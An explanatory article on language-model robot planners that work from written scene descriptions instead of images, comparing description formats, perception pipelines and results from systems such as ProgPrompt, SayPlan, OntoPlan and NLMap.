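# Language-model robot planners that work from written scene descriptions instead of camera images

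## How a robot can plan from text

A household robot that receives an instruction such as "make breakfast" must decide what to do and in what order. It must also work out how to move its arm and wheels for each step. Since 2022, several research groups have given the first task to a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, and left the second to separate robot software. In some of these systems, other software writes down what is in the room, and the language model plans from that text without receiving the camera image.

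The language model is the planner. It chooses the next high-level step, or a sequence of steps, from a list of skills, which are ready-made robot actions with names such as "pick up" or "open". An executor, either a trained neural network or hand-written code, turns the chosen skill into movement. The planner reads a scene description, which lists the objects present and, in some formats, their states (open, dirty) and relations (on, inside). A perception module produces this description from camera images. After each skill, the camera records the changed room and the cycle repeats.

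Zeng, Attarian and colleagues (2022), in *Socratic Models*, built an early version of the whole chain in a simulator, which is software that models a robot and its surroundings. An object detector listed the blocks and bowls on a table. A language model took that list and a person's request and wrote steps, such as picking up the red block and placing it on the blue one. A robot controller that could already follow short commands then moved the simulated arm. They connected these existing parts through language and trained nothing new for the demonstration.

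### One run in a kitchen

Suppose the instruction is "put the milk away and bring me a clean mug". A milk carton and two mugs stand on the counter, one of the mugs is dirty, and the fridge is closed. The robot has one gripper. A perception module might write:

*milk_1 on counter; mug_1 on counter, clean; mug_2 on counter, dirty; fridge_1 closed; gripper empty.*

Tying a word in the plan to one particular object is called grounding. The numbers in the object names make this possible here, since "mug" alone could mean either of two objects. The planner has to supply the rest from general knowledge, including that milk goes in the fridge, that the fridge must be open first, and that a robot with one gripper should open the door before it picks anything up.

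| Turn | New in the scene description | Skill the planner calls | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The full list above | open fridge_1 | The door opens |
| 2 | fridge_1 open | pick up milk_1 | The carton slips and stays on the counter |
| 3 | Nothing: milk_1 on counter, gripper empty | pick up milk_1 | The grip holds |
| 4 | milk_1 in gripper | put milk_1 in fridge_1 | The carton is on the shelf |
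| 5 | milk_1 in fridge_1, gripper empty | close fridge_1 | The door shuts |
| 6 | fridge_1 closed, milk_1 out of sight | pick up mug_1 | The grip holds |
| 7 | mug_1 in gripper | hand mug_1 to user | The user has the mug |
| 8 | mug_1 with user, gripper empty | stop | The run ends |

At turn 3 the planner repeats a step because the new description shows that the first attempt failed. In closed-loop operation like this, the planner receives new observations as the robot acts and can change its plan. An open-loop planner writes one plan at the start and never revises it, so here it would have moved an empty gripper into the fridge, shut the door and left the milk on the counter.

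Closed-loop planning helps even when nothing in the room moves by itself. *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications* (Wang, Karnik and colleagues, 2025) compared the two modes on four pick-and-place tasks with three models. The closed-loop planner wrote a new plan only when a step failed, but it still got all the objects into place more often in all 12 combinations of task and model, by 21.7% on average. Seven of the 12 differences were statistically significant. Replanning did little to help the planner meet the tasks' logical constraints, probably because a plan can break a rule without any step failing, and the planner then has no failure to trigger a new plan.

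At turn 6 the milk is behind a closed door, out of view of any camera. The planner can locate it only from a record of earlier turns. Without that record, it might start looking for the milk again.

The usual score for such runs is the success rate, the share of tasks that end in the required final state. A robot that puts the milk away but then brings the dirty mug fails the task and scores the same as one that did nothing. Some researchers therefore also give partial credit, such as the share of required end conditions that the robot reached, which would be one half in this case. A fridge left open counts against the robot only if the test's writer listed a closed fridge among those conditions.

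### Notation

Let *o* be the current camera image, *g* the instruction and *h* the history of earlier steps and observations. The perception module *D* produces a description *d*, and the planner *P* chooses the next skill *a*:

*d = D(o, g, h)*

*a = P(g, d, h)*

*D* takes the instruction as an input because a useful description may depend on the task. For this instruction, the description should say whether the mugs are clean but can leave out the colour of the tiles. *D* also takes the history as an input so that it can keep listing the milk after the door has closed. Simpler perception modules do not use one or both of these inputs.

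A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also takes images as input. A direct visual planner is a VLM that chooses skills from the images themselves, with no written description in between:

*a = P(g, o, h)*

The two formulas imply that a text description can leave out information the planner needs. Two kitchens might be identical except that the clean mug is on the left in one and on the right in the other. If *D* writes only "two mugs on the counter" for both, *P* receives the same input and has no basis for acting differently. If the two kitchens are equally common, the planner will fetch the dirty mug half the time, and a better language model will not help. A direct visual planner does not have this limit in principle, but it must find the dirt in the pixels, and a VLM that does this badly can perform worse than a text planner with a good perception module. Only experiments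 with real components can show which error is larger.

A vision-language-action model also does without named skills. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) describes the first such model, Google's RT-2 from 2023. RT-2 took a prompt and a camera image and produced numbers specifying the gripper's position, rotation and opening. After the robot moved a few inches, the model received a new image and repeated the process, which could take dozens of rounds for a single task. In a layered system, such a model can serve as the executor, with "pick up mug_1" as its prompt.

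### Why the interface was text

Researchers first gave robot planners written scene descriptions because the language models of 2020 to 2022 accepted only text. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) notes that such models typically learned from text alone, while separate models learned from images paired with captions. A researcher who wanted to use what a model like OpenAI's GPT-3 had learned about kitchens therefore had to describe the kitchen in words.

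Researchers first asked how much a model could do without any information about the room. *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (Huang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-3 and Codex, a related model trained on program code. The prompt gave one example household task with its steps, then named a new task, and the model wrote the steps for it. "Zero-shot" means that the models received no further training for the job. The test used 88 tasks in VirtualHome, a simulator of household activities with 42 basic actions. Ten people judged whether each plan would accomplish its task. Separately, the simulator's rules determined whether the plan could run. Each step had to use an allowed action and a recognised object, and meet conditions such as opening the fridge before taking milk out of it.

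The judges accepted 78% of the plans from the largest GPT-3 and 70% of the plans that people had written for the same tasks, though those people had worked in a restrictive graphical editor. But only 8% of GPT-3's plans could run in the simulator, and wording caused much of the problem. For example, "microwave the chocolate milk" is clear to a person but matches no action in the simulator, and "open TV" should have been "switch on TV".

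Huang and colleagues' remedy was to translate each step into the nearest allowed one. They listed all 47,522 steps that the simulator permitted and used a second language model, *f*, to convert phrases into vectors, so that phrases with similar meanings received similar vectors. For each phrase *â* that the planner proposed and each permitted step *e*, they computed

*score = cos( f(â), f(e) ) + β · L(â)*

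where the first term measures similarity of meaning, *L(â)* is the average log-probability that the planner assigned to its own phrase, and *β* sets the balance between the two. The highest-scoring *e* became the next step. It also went back into the prompt in place of the original wording, so that later steps built on something the simulator could do. They also replaced the fixed worked example with the one most similar to the new task. The share of runnable plans rose from 18% to 79% for Codex and from 8% to 73% for GPT-3. The judges liked the results less: correctness fell from 65% to 55% and from 78% to 66%.

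None of this gave the planner any information about the room. In the notation above, it computed *a = P(g, h)*, without *d*, and *h* held only its own earlier steps. Huang and colleagues list this as a limitation and compare the planner to people who write out a household activity from "imagination". They also had to assume one object of each kind, so the planner could not handle a task like stacking two plates. The method fails on the two mugs for the same reason. The plan can include "grab mug", but the simulator then assigns the mug.

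A dinner plan that needs chicken is useless if there is none in the fridge. To avoid such plans, *ProgPrompt* (Singh, Blukis and colleagues, 2022) lists the available objects and actions in the prompt, which is written as a Python program. On ten VirtualHome tasks, with GPT-3 as the planner for both methods, ProgPrompt had a success rate of 0.34, compared with 0.00 for Huang and colleagues' method.

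The object list explains only part of that result. Singh and colleagues also tried a prompt that described the objects in ordinary English. It too scored 0.00, although it met 42% of the required end conditions, compared with 21% for the method with no list. The program format evidently mattered a great deal, as did checks inside the plan, such as confirming that the robot was near the salmon before it tried to grab it. Without these checks, the success rate fell to 0.28. In the simulator, the checks used an oracle description, which was copied from the simulator's true state and so had no perception errors. On a real arm, Singh and colleagues used an object detector to make the list and dropped the checks because of "real world uncertainty".

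### Text as a choice

By late 2026, the leading models read images well and can direct a robot from them, so the original reason for planning from text no longer applies. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, ran four of these models (Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol) in a closed loop from camera images, robot measurements and optional depth readings. The models scored 86 to 99% on following instructions, which included picking objects by colour, size or a logical condition, and 69 to 83% on spatial reasoning. On general manipulation, such as pouring and scooping, they scored 39 to 47%, while specialised robot models in the same comparison scored 63 to 66%. *From Reasoning to Action* (2026) describes an even simpler setup, in which models of this class identify objects, estimate their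 positions and plan motions from raw camera images without outside perception software or a skill library.

These tests are harder than the planner's job because the models had to specify movements as well as decide what to do. The results suggest that the models are better at deciding. *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from trials with a two-armed robot, where the general-purpose model made good task-level decisions but handled physical contact poorly. This supports keeping a separate executor, but it doesn't help decide whether the planner should read text or images.

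In *AgentRoboCritic*, Du, Kuang and colleagues (2026) classified the failed actions of GPT-6 Astra on 12 benchmarks and attributed only 0.2% to a wrong object, order or category. This figure is easy to over-read because they judged each action against the model's own stated intention. If a robot says it will pick up the left mug and does so, the action doesn't count as this kind of error, even if the robot was asked for a clean mug and the left one is dirty. The instruction-following scores are better evidence of whether the model chose the right object.

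Long tasks remain difficult. In *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench*, Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra colour images and position readings for the robot's grippers and base, but no object list or data from the simulator's true state. It succeeded on 73.2% of short tasks and 27.3% of long ones, or 46.7% overall. It still had some help from text, because the prompt included a written procedure that another copy of the model had derived from one demonstration. In *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) points out that Astra also pauses for seconds between movements and is far too large to run on board a robot.

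Builders can now choose between text and images, so the case for text rests on other advantages. One is that people can inspect it. Zeng and colleagues speak of an "interpretable window, through language", and in the kitchen example, a log entry that reads "mug_2 clean" would let someone locate the fault at once. The log shows what information the planner had, but not why it chose a step. Another claimed advantage is that builders can install a better detector without retraining the planner, at least if the new detector uses the same names for things.

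Text is also a compact way to store past observations. Zeng and colleagues captioned the key moments of a first-person video and combined the captions into a written log. A language model then used the log to answer questions such as when the wearer had last drunk coffee. Written descriptions also let a text-only model plan from a scene, which still matters when the best available model, or the only one that fits on the robot, cannot take images.

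The claimed drawback of planning from text is that the planner loses any detail the description omits. Zeng and colleagues found that their image-captioning system often missed attributes, such as the colour of a shirt, and spatial relations between objects. In *PaLM-E*, Driess, Xia and colleagues (2023) considered text alone "insufficient for many tasks where the geometric configuration of the scene is important". But written descriptions can also help with geometry. Wang and colleagues gave their VLMs both images and written object coordinates because the models they tested, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, could not estimate positions well enough from the images alone.

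## Choosing what the description says

The planner produces the same plan for any two scenes with the same description, as with the two kitchens that differ only in where the clean mug stands. The main decision in designing a description is therefore which scenes the planner must tell apart.

A description is sufficient for a task if the best possible plan made from it is as good as the best possible plan made from the image. To put this in numbers, take a group of images that all produce the same description. Let *p(o)* be the share of cases in which image *o* occurs, and *V(a, o)* the chance that plan *a* completes the task when the image is *o*. A planner that sees the images can choose a different plan for each, so its best possible success rate is

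*Σ p(o) · [max over a of V(a, o)]*

A planner that reads the description must use one plan for the whole group, so its best possible rate is

*max over a of [Σ p(o) · V(a, o)]*

The rate from text cannot exceed the rate from images. The two are equal when one plan is best for every image in the group, and the description is sufficient when this holds for every group. If the two kitchens are equally common, the rate is 1 from images and ½ from text. If the clean mug is on the left four times in five, always taking the left mug raises the rate from text to 0.8. Leaving out the colour of the tiles also groups different images together, but it does not lower the rate because the same plan works for all of them.

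Whether a description is detailed enough depends on the task and the robot's skills. "Two mugs on the counter" is enough for an instruction that concerns only the milk. It is also enough for a robot with an "inspect" skill, which can take an extra step to look at one mug before deciding.

A language model can plan badly even when the description contains the facts it needs. In *OntoPlan* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a language model looked up the relevant facts about a building and wrote down the goal, and a conventional search program then worked out the steps. This system completed 89% of 150 simulated household tasks. When the language model wrote the steps itself from the facts it had looked up, it completed 31%. That version also could not replan, but most of the drop probably came from weak planning rather than missing facts.

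### One kitchen in five formats

The table shows the example kitchen in five formats, with a grid as a variant of coordinates. Token counts are estimates. A token is a word or part of a word, and numbers and punctuation use up tokens quickly.

| Format | The example kitchen | Tokens | Tasks it supports | What it drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object list | milk, mug, mug, counter, fridge | 10 | Those where any object of the right kind will do | Which mug is which, states, positions |
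| Identifiers, states and relations | milk_1 on counter; mug_1 on counter, clean; mug_2 on counter, dirty; fridge_1 closed; gripper empty | 35 | Choosing the clean mug, opening the fridge first | Distances, sizes, free space |
| Coordinates (metres) | milk_1 (0.42, 1.10, 0.95); mug_1 (0.71, 1.08, 0.94); mug_2 (0.95, 1.12, 0.94); fridge_1 (2.30, 0.40, 0.90) | 70 | Lining objects up, finding the nearest one | Clean or dirty, open or closed, shape |
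| Grid cells | counter: [2, 3], [2, 5], [2, 7]; milk: [2, 4]; mug: [2, 6], [2, 8]; fridge: [2, 10], [3, 10] | 60 | Moving around the room | Height, states, anything smaller than a cell |
| Caption | A carton of milk and two mugs, one of them dirty, stand on a counter beside a closed fridge. | 22 | Recognising the room, answering general questions | Which mug is dirty, exact positions |
| Scene graph | kitchen → counter_1, fridge_1 (closed); counter_1 → milk_1, mug_1 (clean), mug_2 (dirty); kitchen ↔ hall; robot in kitchen, gripper empty | 55 (about 230 with full fields) | Tasks that span several rooms | Shape, clutter, exact pose |

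Longer descriptions are not always more useful. The second format uses 35 tokens and gives the planner enough information to choose the right mug, while the list of coordinates uses twice as many and leaves out whether a mug is dirty. The caption includes the fact that one mug is dirty but not which one, so the planner still has to guess. Builders often combine formats, for instance by adding each object's state to a list of coordinates.

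### Names and numbers

The ProgPrompt system uses the shortest format. Its prompt starts with import statements that name the robot's actions, followed by a Python list of object names, example tasks written as functions, and the header of a new function for the language model to complete. To show why the prompt needs to list actions, Singh and colleagues give a plan for microwaving salmon that includes setting a timer and waiting for it to go off. Without the list, the model has no information about whether the robot can do either.

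The object list contains no states, so the plan relies on built-in checks to find them as it runs. It can therefore work from a description with too little detail for a fixed sequence of steps. But the plan can only check things it has names for, so if both mugs are called "mug", no check can distinguish them.

Coordinates are most useful when the goal is a position. *Natural Language as Policies* (Mikami, Melnik and colleagues, 2024) tested them on VIMABench, a set of simulated tabletop tasks with instructions that mix words and pictures. Each picture was converted into text listing every object's shape, texture and centre coordinates. GPT-3.5 read this text along with one worked example and wrote an action, including the object to move, its rotation, and the start and end points. A simple controller then picked up the object or swept it across the table.

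Adding step-by-step reasoning in plain language to the worked example raised success on tasks with new object placements from 32% to 59%, without any change to the format of the description. The system still did no better than existing methods on most tasks. Mikami and colleagues also left out a task called "twist", in which the robot must turn an object by a particular angle, because their approach could not detect exact rotation. A better language model would not have fixed this, because the angle was missing from its input.

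*R2C* ("Room to Chessboard"), by Bai, Li and colleagues, places objects on a grid so that a language model can steer a robot through a room like a piece on a chessboard. The grid covers 16 m × 16 m and has 64 × 64 cells, each as wide as one robot step (0.25 m). One model labels the objects in the camera image, a depth camera measures their distances, and software flattens the result into a floor plan. The language model receives the robot's position and a list of occupied cells for each kind of object, such as "microwave: [18, 31], [19, 31]". It picks one of the four neighbouring cells as the next move, which is a more detailed decision than choosing a skill.

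Each cell has room for only one label, so when an apple is on a table, only one of them can be listed. R2C gives priority to the object that matters most for the current subgoal, and to smaller objects over larger ones. The same room can therefore produce different text depending on what the robot is looking for. Flattening also removes height, so a mug on a shelf falls in the same cell as whatever is below it, and only one gets the label. The cell lists also do not record whether a mug is clean. R2C needs little of this detail because the model only steers the robot until it can see its target, and then prewritten routines take over.

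Bai and colleagues tested R2C on ALFRED, a simulated benchmark of household tasks. In unfamiliar rooms, GPT-4 completed 24% of a small sample of tasks, and a much smaller model they had trained for the job completed 22% of the full set. Replacing the small model's detected object labels with the true ones raised its score to 35%, and also supplying the correct subgoals raised it to 53%. Much of its failure therefore came from wrong labels and subgoals, not the grid format.

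They also ran 60 trials of freer instructions, such as going to the midpoint between two objects. GPT-4 succeeded in 68% of them when given the grid as text, and GPT-4o in 43% when given it as a picture. This is only weak evidence for text, because the two conditions used different models and a drawing of a grid is a poor substitute for a camera image.

### Sentences about a room

Sentences can describe both what an object looks like and where it is, but they take more space. *Text-Scene* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) turns a video of a room into sentences. It reconstructs the room in 3D, separates it into objects, and uses image-captioning models to describe each one. It then calculates spatial relations from the objects' positions and sizes. When two objects are close together, it writes, for example, that one is above the other, to its left, or at four o'clock from it.

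The wording of object positions made a large difference on ScanRefer, a test in which the model must find an object from a description of it. The model located the right object 18% of the time when the text gave coordinates and dimensions, 39% when it gave simple relations such as "left of", and 59% when the relations included angles. The coordinate version was not missing much information, because nearly all of these relations can be calculated from the coordinates plus a viewing direction. The language model, which had only 7 billion parameters, was bad at the geometry. A larger model might do better, but it is safer to calculate spatial relations in ordinary code and give the planner the results in words.

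Giving the model all captions and relations also hurt its performance, and it scored 47% on the same test. Keeping only the text most relevant to the question raised the score to 54% and cut the response time from 285 to 108 milliseconds. A second round of selection, guided by an overhead picture of the room, raised the score to 59%.

Li and colleagues also wrote a planning benchmark with 3,174 tasks in 636 indoor scenes. Adding the overhead picture raised accuracy from 45.7% to 47.2% on whole tasks and from 58.3% to 65.9% on individual steps. The picture helped select the text and was also an input to the model, so these gains do not measure how much the text alone had left out.

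### Scene graphs for whole buildings

A building contains far more objects than any one task requires. *SayPlan* (Rana, Haviland and colleagues, 2023) therefore stores the building as a scene graph and lets the language model open it room by room. The graph has four levels: floors, rooms, fixed items such as fridges, and movable objects. Extra nodes between rooms show how they connect. The entry for a coffee machine, for instance, records that it is in the kitchen, red, automatic and switched off. It also includes the machine's coordinates and the actions the robot can take with it, such as turning it on.

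All this detail makes the prompt longer. In the office that Rana and colleagues used, an entry took an average of 33 tokens for a movable object, 27 for a fixed item and 8 for a link. At those rates, the example kitchen would need about 230 tokens. The whole office, with 37 rooms and 151 items, needed 6,731. The fixed instructions in the prompt took about 3,900 more. Their version of GPT-4 accepted only 8,192 tokens in total, so the full graph would not have fitted.

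The planner therefore starts with a collapsed graph that shows only the rooms and their connections. Collapsing reduced the office graph to 878 tokens, 87% fewer, and the graph of a three-storey house from 6,598 tokens to 1,817, 72% fewer. The planner can call "expand" to see what is in a room, or "contract" to hide the contents again. Each new prompt lists the rooms the planner has already opened, so it does not need the full record of its search.

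In one example, the instruction is to make Tom a coffee and put it in his room. The search goes as follows:

1. The planner expands Tom's room and finds a wardrobe where it could leave the coffee.
2. It expands the kitchen and finds the coffee machine, but no mug.
3. It expands Jack's room, finds nothing useful and contracts it.
4. It expands Bob's room, finds the mug inside a wardrobe and ends the search.

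The planner then writes the steps, naming only the rooms the robot must visit. A path planner finds the route between them with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method. Next, a simulator checks the plan against the graph for impossible steps. In this case it returned "coffee mug is not accessible" because Bob's wardrobe was closed, and the planner added a step to open it. The planner could revise the plan this way up to five times.

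With GPT-4, the search found a suitable part of the graph for 87% of simple requests and 73% of complex ones. GPT-3.5 never got above 7%. Rana and colleagues then tested complete plans on 15 simple and 15 long tasks in the office. They judged 93% of the plans for simple tasks correct, meaning roughly that the plan did what a person would do, and all of those plans could run in the simulator. For the long tasks, 73% were correct and 87% could run. Because each group had only 15 tasks, a single plan changes these figures by almost seven points.

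SayPlan did much worse in a later test. Nam and colleagues rebuilt it with GPT-4o and ran it on their own 150 tasks, in buildings with 50 to about 1,270 objects. It completed 27% of the tasks and used 216,000 tokens per task. OntoPlan completed 89% and used 18,100 tokens per task. The scoring was stricter than in the original study, since a single impossible step or broken rule counted as failure, and the rebuilt version may differ from the original. A plausible reason for SayPlan's higher token use is that it adds everything in an opened room to the prompt, whereas OntoPlan searches for particular objects.

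It is less clear that a shorter description leads to better plans. When Nam and colleagues gave their system the text of the entire scene, its success rate fell only from 89% to 87%, but in the largest buildings the tokens per task rose from 19,700 to 72,700. For GPT-4o, selecting facts therefore mainly saved money and time. The small Text-Scene model also became more accurate when it was given less text, so selection probably matters most for a model small enough to run on the robot.

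A graph can also replace a growing record of past observations. In *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models*, Li, Yan and Mortazavi (2026) updated a single graph after each step. Their prompts averaged about 12,300 tokens per step, compared with 57,400 for ReAct, a common method that keeps the full history as text.

### What words carry badly and well

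Shape, clutter and exact pose are hard to put into words. Describing the inside of a full drawer, or the gap between two bottles, would take many numbers, and the Text-Scene results suggest that a small model would use them poorly. These details sometimes affect which steps the robot needs to take, as well as how it moves. Singh and colleagues give the example of a robot that must pull out a rack before it can put a dish on an oven tray. An executor that can only place dishes will get stuck, and a planner given the description "oven open" lacks the information to add the step of pulling out the rack.

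The planner can often work without the geometry itself if the description states whether a skill would work now. Other software can calculate this from depth data and the reach of the arm. For example, given the line "mug_2 not reachable, blocked by milk_1", the planner can move the milk first. This works for problems the builder has foreseen. It is much less practical for a task like stacking oddly shaped objects, where every placement changes what will balance next.

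Words are better than images for facts that a camera cannot see. The SayPlan tasks include closing Jason's cabinet and putting Will's drone on his desk, and the room names in the graph identify whose office is whose. Text can also state rules. One SayPlan request includes the rule that an object called J64M must stay below 0 °C, which suggests where to look for it. One OntoPlan task is to open every closed door except the one to the home office.

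Text can also describe objects in rooms the robot cannot currently see, like the mug in Bob's wardrobe. This is only useful if the description is still correct. SayPlan starts from a finished map and assumes that nothing has moved since someone made it.

Even when the graph contains the right facts, the language model may reason about them incorrectly. SayPlan consistently failed on simple requests that involved negation, such as finding a bathroom without a toilet. It also had trouble counting objects and comparing distances. As with spatial relations, ordinary code can do these calculations and add the answers to the description.

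OntoPlan uses logical rules to add such facts automatically. For example, if the robot is carrying an object, the software infers that the object is in the same room as the robot. In one medium-sized building, rules like this expanded 2,908 recorded facts to 19,394. The planner can look these facts up instead of working them out.

### Working out the fields from skills and goals

The planner needs to know which skills can run now and whether the robot has reached the goal. A builder can use this to decide what the description must include:

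1. For each skill, list its preconditions, which are the facts that must be true before it can run.
2. For each kind of task, list the required end conditions and any rules the robot must follow on the way.
3. Collect every property and relation that appears in these lists. These are the fields of the description.
4. Give objects of the same kind separate identifiers if any of their fields could differ.
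5. Include a value for "unknown", so that the planner does not mistake a missing fact for a negative one.

For the example kitchen, the first three steps give the following:

| Skill or goal | What must be true | Fields |
|---|---|---|
| Open the fridge | Fridge closed and within reach, gripper empty | Open or closed, reachable, gripper contents |
| Pick up an object | Object within reach and not behind a closed door, gripper empty | Location, open or closed, reachable, gripper contents |
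| Put the milk in the fridge | Milk in gripper, fridge open and within reach | Gripper contents, open or closed, reachable |
| Hand a mug to the user | Mug in gripper, user within reach | Gripper contents, reachable |
| Goal: milk put away | Milk in fridge, fridge closed | Location, open or closed |
| Goal: clean mug delivered | User has a mug, and it is clean | Location, clean or dirty |

This gives five fields: location, open or closed, clean or dirty, gripper contents and reachability. The description in the original kitchen example has no reachability field, which caused no trouble because everything, including the user, happened to be within reach. If the milk had been in front of the clean mug, the planner might have kept trying to pick up the mug even though the arm could not reach it.

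Nam and colleagues apply the same principle strictly. Every type of object and every relation in their description has an exact counterpart in the rules for the robot's skills, which they write in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. OntoPlan returned a plan for 149 of the 150 tasks, and none of those plans broke a precondition. But the facts in the descriptions came from the benchmark's annotations, so these results do not show how the system would handle perception errors.

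Most of OntoPlan's remaining failures came from matching a phrase in the instruction to the wrong object or place. Goals are harder to prepare for than skills because a robot's skills are fixed, while a user can refer to an object in any way, such as "the book I was reading yesterday". If someone asks for the blue mug, the five fields above are not enough. The builder can add a free-text field for features like colour, or let the planner query the perception module about a particular object.

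Sometimes only the user can resolve an ambiguity. On ten deliberately ambiguous instructions, OntoPlan reached the goal once when it had to rely on its own assumptions and eight times when a person answered its questions.

A builder can test the chosen fields before writing any perception software by writing descriptions by hand for two scenes that need different plans, such as one with the clean mug on the left and one with it on the right. If the two descriptions are identical, another field is needed. If removing a field never makes such a pair identical, the planner doesn't need that field for the tasks tested.

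## Producing the description from camera images

The perception module fills in the fields the builder chose, using camera images. In the example kitchen, it must identify the milk, the mugs and the fridge, work out where each one is, and determine states such as whether a mug is clean or the fridge is open. If it makes a mistake, the planner receives an incorrect line of text that looks like a correct one.

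### Six steps and their errors

Producing the description from camera images takes six steps, although one model may do several of them at once. The table shows how an error at each step might appear in the description. In the real kitchen, mug_1 is clean and mug_2 is dirty.

| Step | What can go wrong | Faulty text |
|---|---|---|
| Detect objects | The milk hides a mug | No mug_2 |
| Name them | The carton looks like juice | juice_1 on counter |
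| Estimate position and state | The dirt is on the far side of the mug | mug_2 clean |
| Merge views | Two views put the same mug in different places | mug_1, mug_2 and mug_3 on counter |
| Assign identifiers | The labels swap when someone moves the mugs | mug_1 dirty, mug_2 clean |
| Write the text | A rule mistakes "in front of" for "inside" | milk_1 in fridge_1 |

In *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception*, Oloo, Altaweel and colleagues (2026) carried out these steps on a wheeled robot with an arm. The robot explores the rooms with a camera that also measures depth. Software combines the images into a 3D map and divides it into objects. It stores each object's identifier, centre and bounding box, along with a vector for matching the object to words. Geometric rules then determine the relations between objects. An object is "on" another if its centre lies just above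 the other's surface, "inside" if its box fits within the other's, and "near" if their centres are close enough. These rules are easy to inspect but fail in predictable ways. For example, a spoon that sticks out of a mug does not count as "inside" it, because the spoon's box extends past the rim.

An object's identifier needs to stay the same from one image to the next, or the planner's record of earlier steps may no longer refer to the right objects. *ProAct-VLM* (2026) describes a perception module that tracks objects in real time and uses the same identifiers in its structured description and on the images it passes to a vision-language model.

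Ordinary code can flag contradictions in the description, such as "mug_1 in gripper" and "gripper empty". A mug missing from the description is harder to catch, because the text is the same as it would be if the mug did not exist.

### Detectors, captions and questions

A builder can get the facts for the scene description from an object detector, a vision-language model (VLM) that describes the whole image, or a VLM that answers specific questions about it.

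A detector with a fixed vocabulary recognises only the kinds of object in its training data. Such a detector works well for specialised equipment that general models rarely see. In *TrySee*, Hofele, Trapp and colleagues (2026) tested a VLM planner on 55 image sequences from five settings with such equipment, including computer assembly and an aircraft cockpit. The planner was correct in 3.6% of sequences with the images alone, 20.0% when written descriptions of the objects were added, and 83.6% when object labels with coloured outlines were added instead.

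In four of the five settings, Hofele and colleagues drew the labels and outlines by hand, so most of this gain assumes an error-free detector. In the fifth, a real robot took apart devices that measure heat from radiators, using a detector that needed only 181 labelled examples. The share of correct plans rose from 18.2% to 100%, but the test covered just 11 sequences. The main VLM dated from 2024, and a newer one might recognise more parts unaided.

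An open-vocabulary detector compares parts of an image with any phrase the builder supplies. Many such detectors use CLIP, a model that gives matching images and phrases similar vectors. This lets the robot look for a "purple toy unicorn" without special training. But the software needs a threshold for how similar the vectors must be to count as a match, and if it is too low, the detector reports objects that aren't in the image.

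The tabletop robot in Socratic Models was one case of an early, more general proposal. Zeng and colleagues define a Socratic Model as a network of models in which each link carries language. Fixed templates insert one model's output into the next model's prompt. Their captioning system works as follows:

1. CLIP compares the image with long lists of places and objects, and picks the best matches.
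2. GPT-3 receives these words and writes 20 possible captions.
3. CLIP compares the captions with the image and keeps the best one.

The last step compares the language model's captions with the image, but it can only choose among those captions. For a photo that another system captioned as a bunch of bananas on a table, Zeng and colleagues' system described an outdoor market with "everything from plantains to Japanese bananas". The caption does not indicate to a planner which of those details came from the image. On a standard test of similarity to human captions, the system scored 44.5 without training for the task. An earlier method, also without such training, scored 18.0, and a captioner trained on the dataset used for the test scored 152.4.

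A current VLM can write a much better caption in one step, but it still selects which details to include. Asking it questions removes that choice. Oloo and colleagues take their questions from the conditions for the robot's next skill. Before the robot picks up a cup, for instance, the software asks the VLM whether the cup is on the table, using five different wordings, and takes the majority answer. If the answers are consistent, the software also asks whether the view is good enough to tell. If the view is not good enough or the answers conflict, the VLM suggests a direction to move and the robot looks again.

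The additional question matters because the five wordings all ask about the same image, so their answers are not independent observations. If the milk hides the mug, all five answers may be wrong in the same way. The check is also imperfect because the same VLM judges its own view. Once the robot has used all its allowed viewpoints, the software records the majority answer anyway, so a guess can still enter the description as a fact.

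Oloo and colleagues' robot completed 88% of 100 real household trials. OK-Robot, an existing system that did not choose new viewpoints, completed 76%. The systems also differed in other ways, so the gap may not be due only to choosing new viewpoints.

| Source of the text | What it covers | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-vocabulary detector | Kinds of object in its training data | Leaves out or misnames other objects |
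| Open-vocabulary detector | Any phrase the software looks up | Reports objects that are absent |
| VLM caption | Whatever the model mentions | Leaves out states, adds plausible details |
| VLM answers | The facts in the questions | Gives a wrong answer, misses anything outside the questions |

An object detector and a vision-language model (VLM) work well together because the detector can supply the object list and positions, while the VLM can answer questions about states that are hard to detect, such as whether a mug is clean.

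### Searching a stored map

A robot that works in the same kitchen every day can save what it has seen. *Open-vocabulary Queryable Scene Representations for Real World Planning* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2022) presents NLMap, a map that stores objects without naming them. The robot first explores, and software picks out every image region that looks like an object. For each one, the map stores an estimated position and size, and vectors from two models, CLIP and the open-vocabulary detector ViLD.

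The software names objects only after someone gives an instruction. A language model first lists objects the task may involve. For an instruction to heat up a taco, it might list a taco and a microwave. The software converts each name into a vector and finds the four stored image regions that match it best. It then merges regions that seem to show the same object and drops any object with a low score. The planner receives the names of the remaining objects.

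To merge the views, NLMap treats each sighting as a blurred spot on a floor plan, with a blur proportional to the object's size. It compares two spots with a standard measure called the KL divergence. For two sightings of equal estimated size, this reduces to

*difference = d² / (2σ²)*

where *d* is the distance between the estimated positions and *σ* is the width of the blur. If the difference is above a set limit, the map treats them as two objects. A gap of 20 cm might therefore separate two mugs, while two sightings of a fridge 20 cm apart would count as one fridge. If the position estimates are poor, one mug becomes two, and if two mugs stand very close together, they may become one.

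The software multiplies the best match score in a group of *n* sightings by

*1 + t − t/n*

where *t* is a constant. An object seen from several places therefore scores higher than one that appeared in a single image, but each further sighting adds less.

Chen and colleagues searched for 50 common objects in two kitchens, after removing some of them. The map gave the right result for 82% of objects in one kitchen and 64% in the other. Without merging, the figures were 80% and 47%. Merging probably helped by removing false matches that appeared from only one angle.

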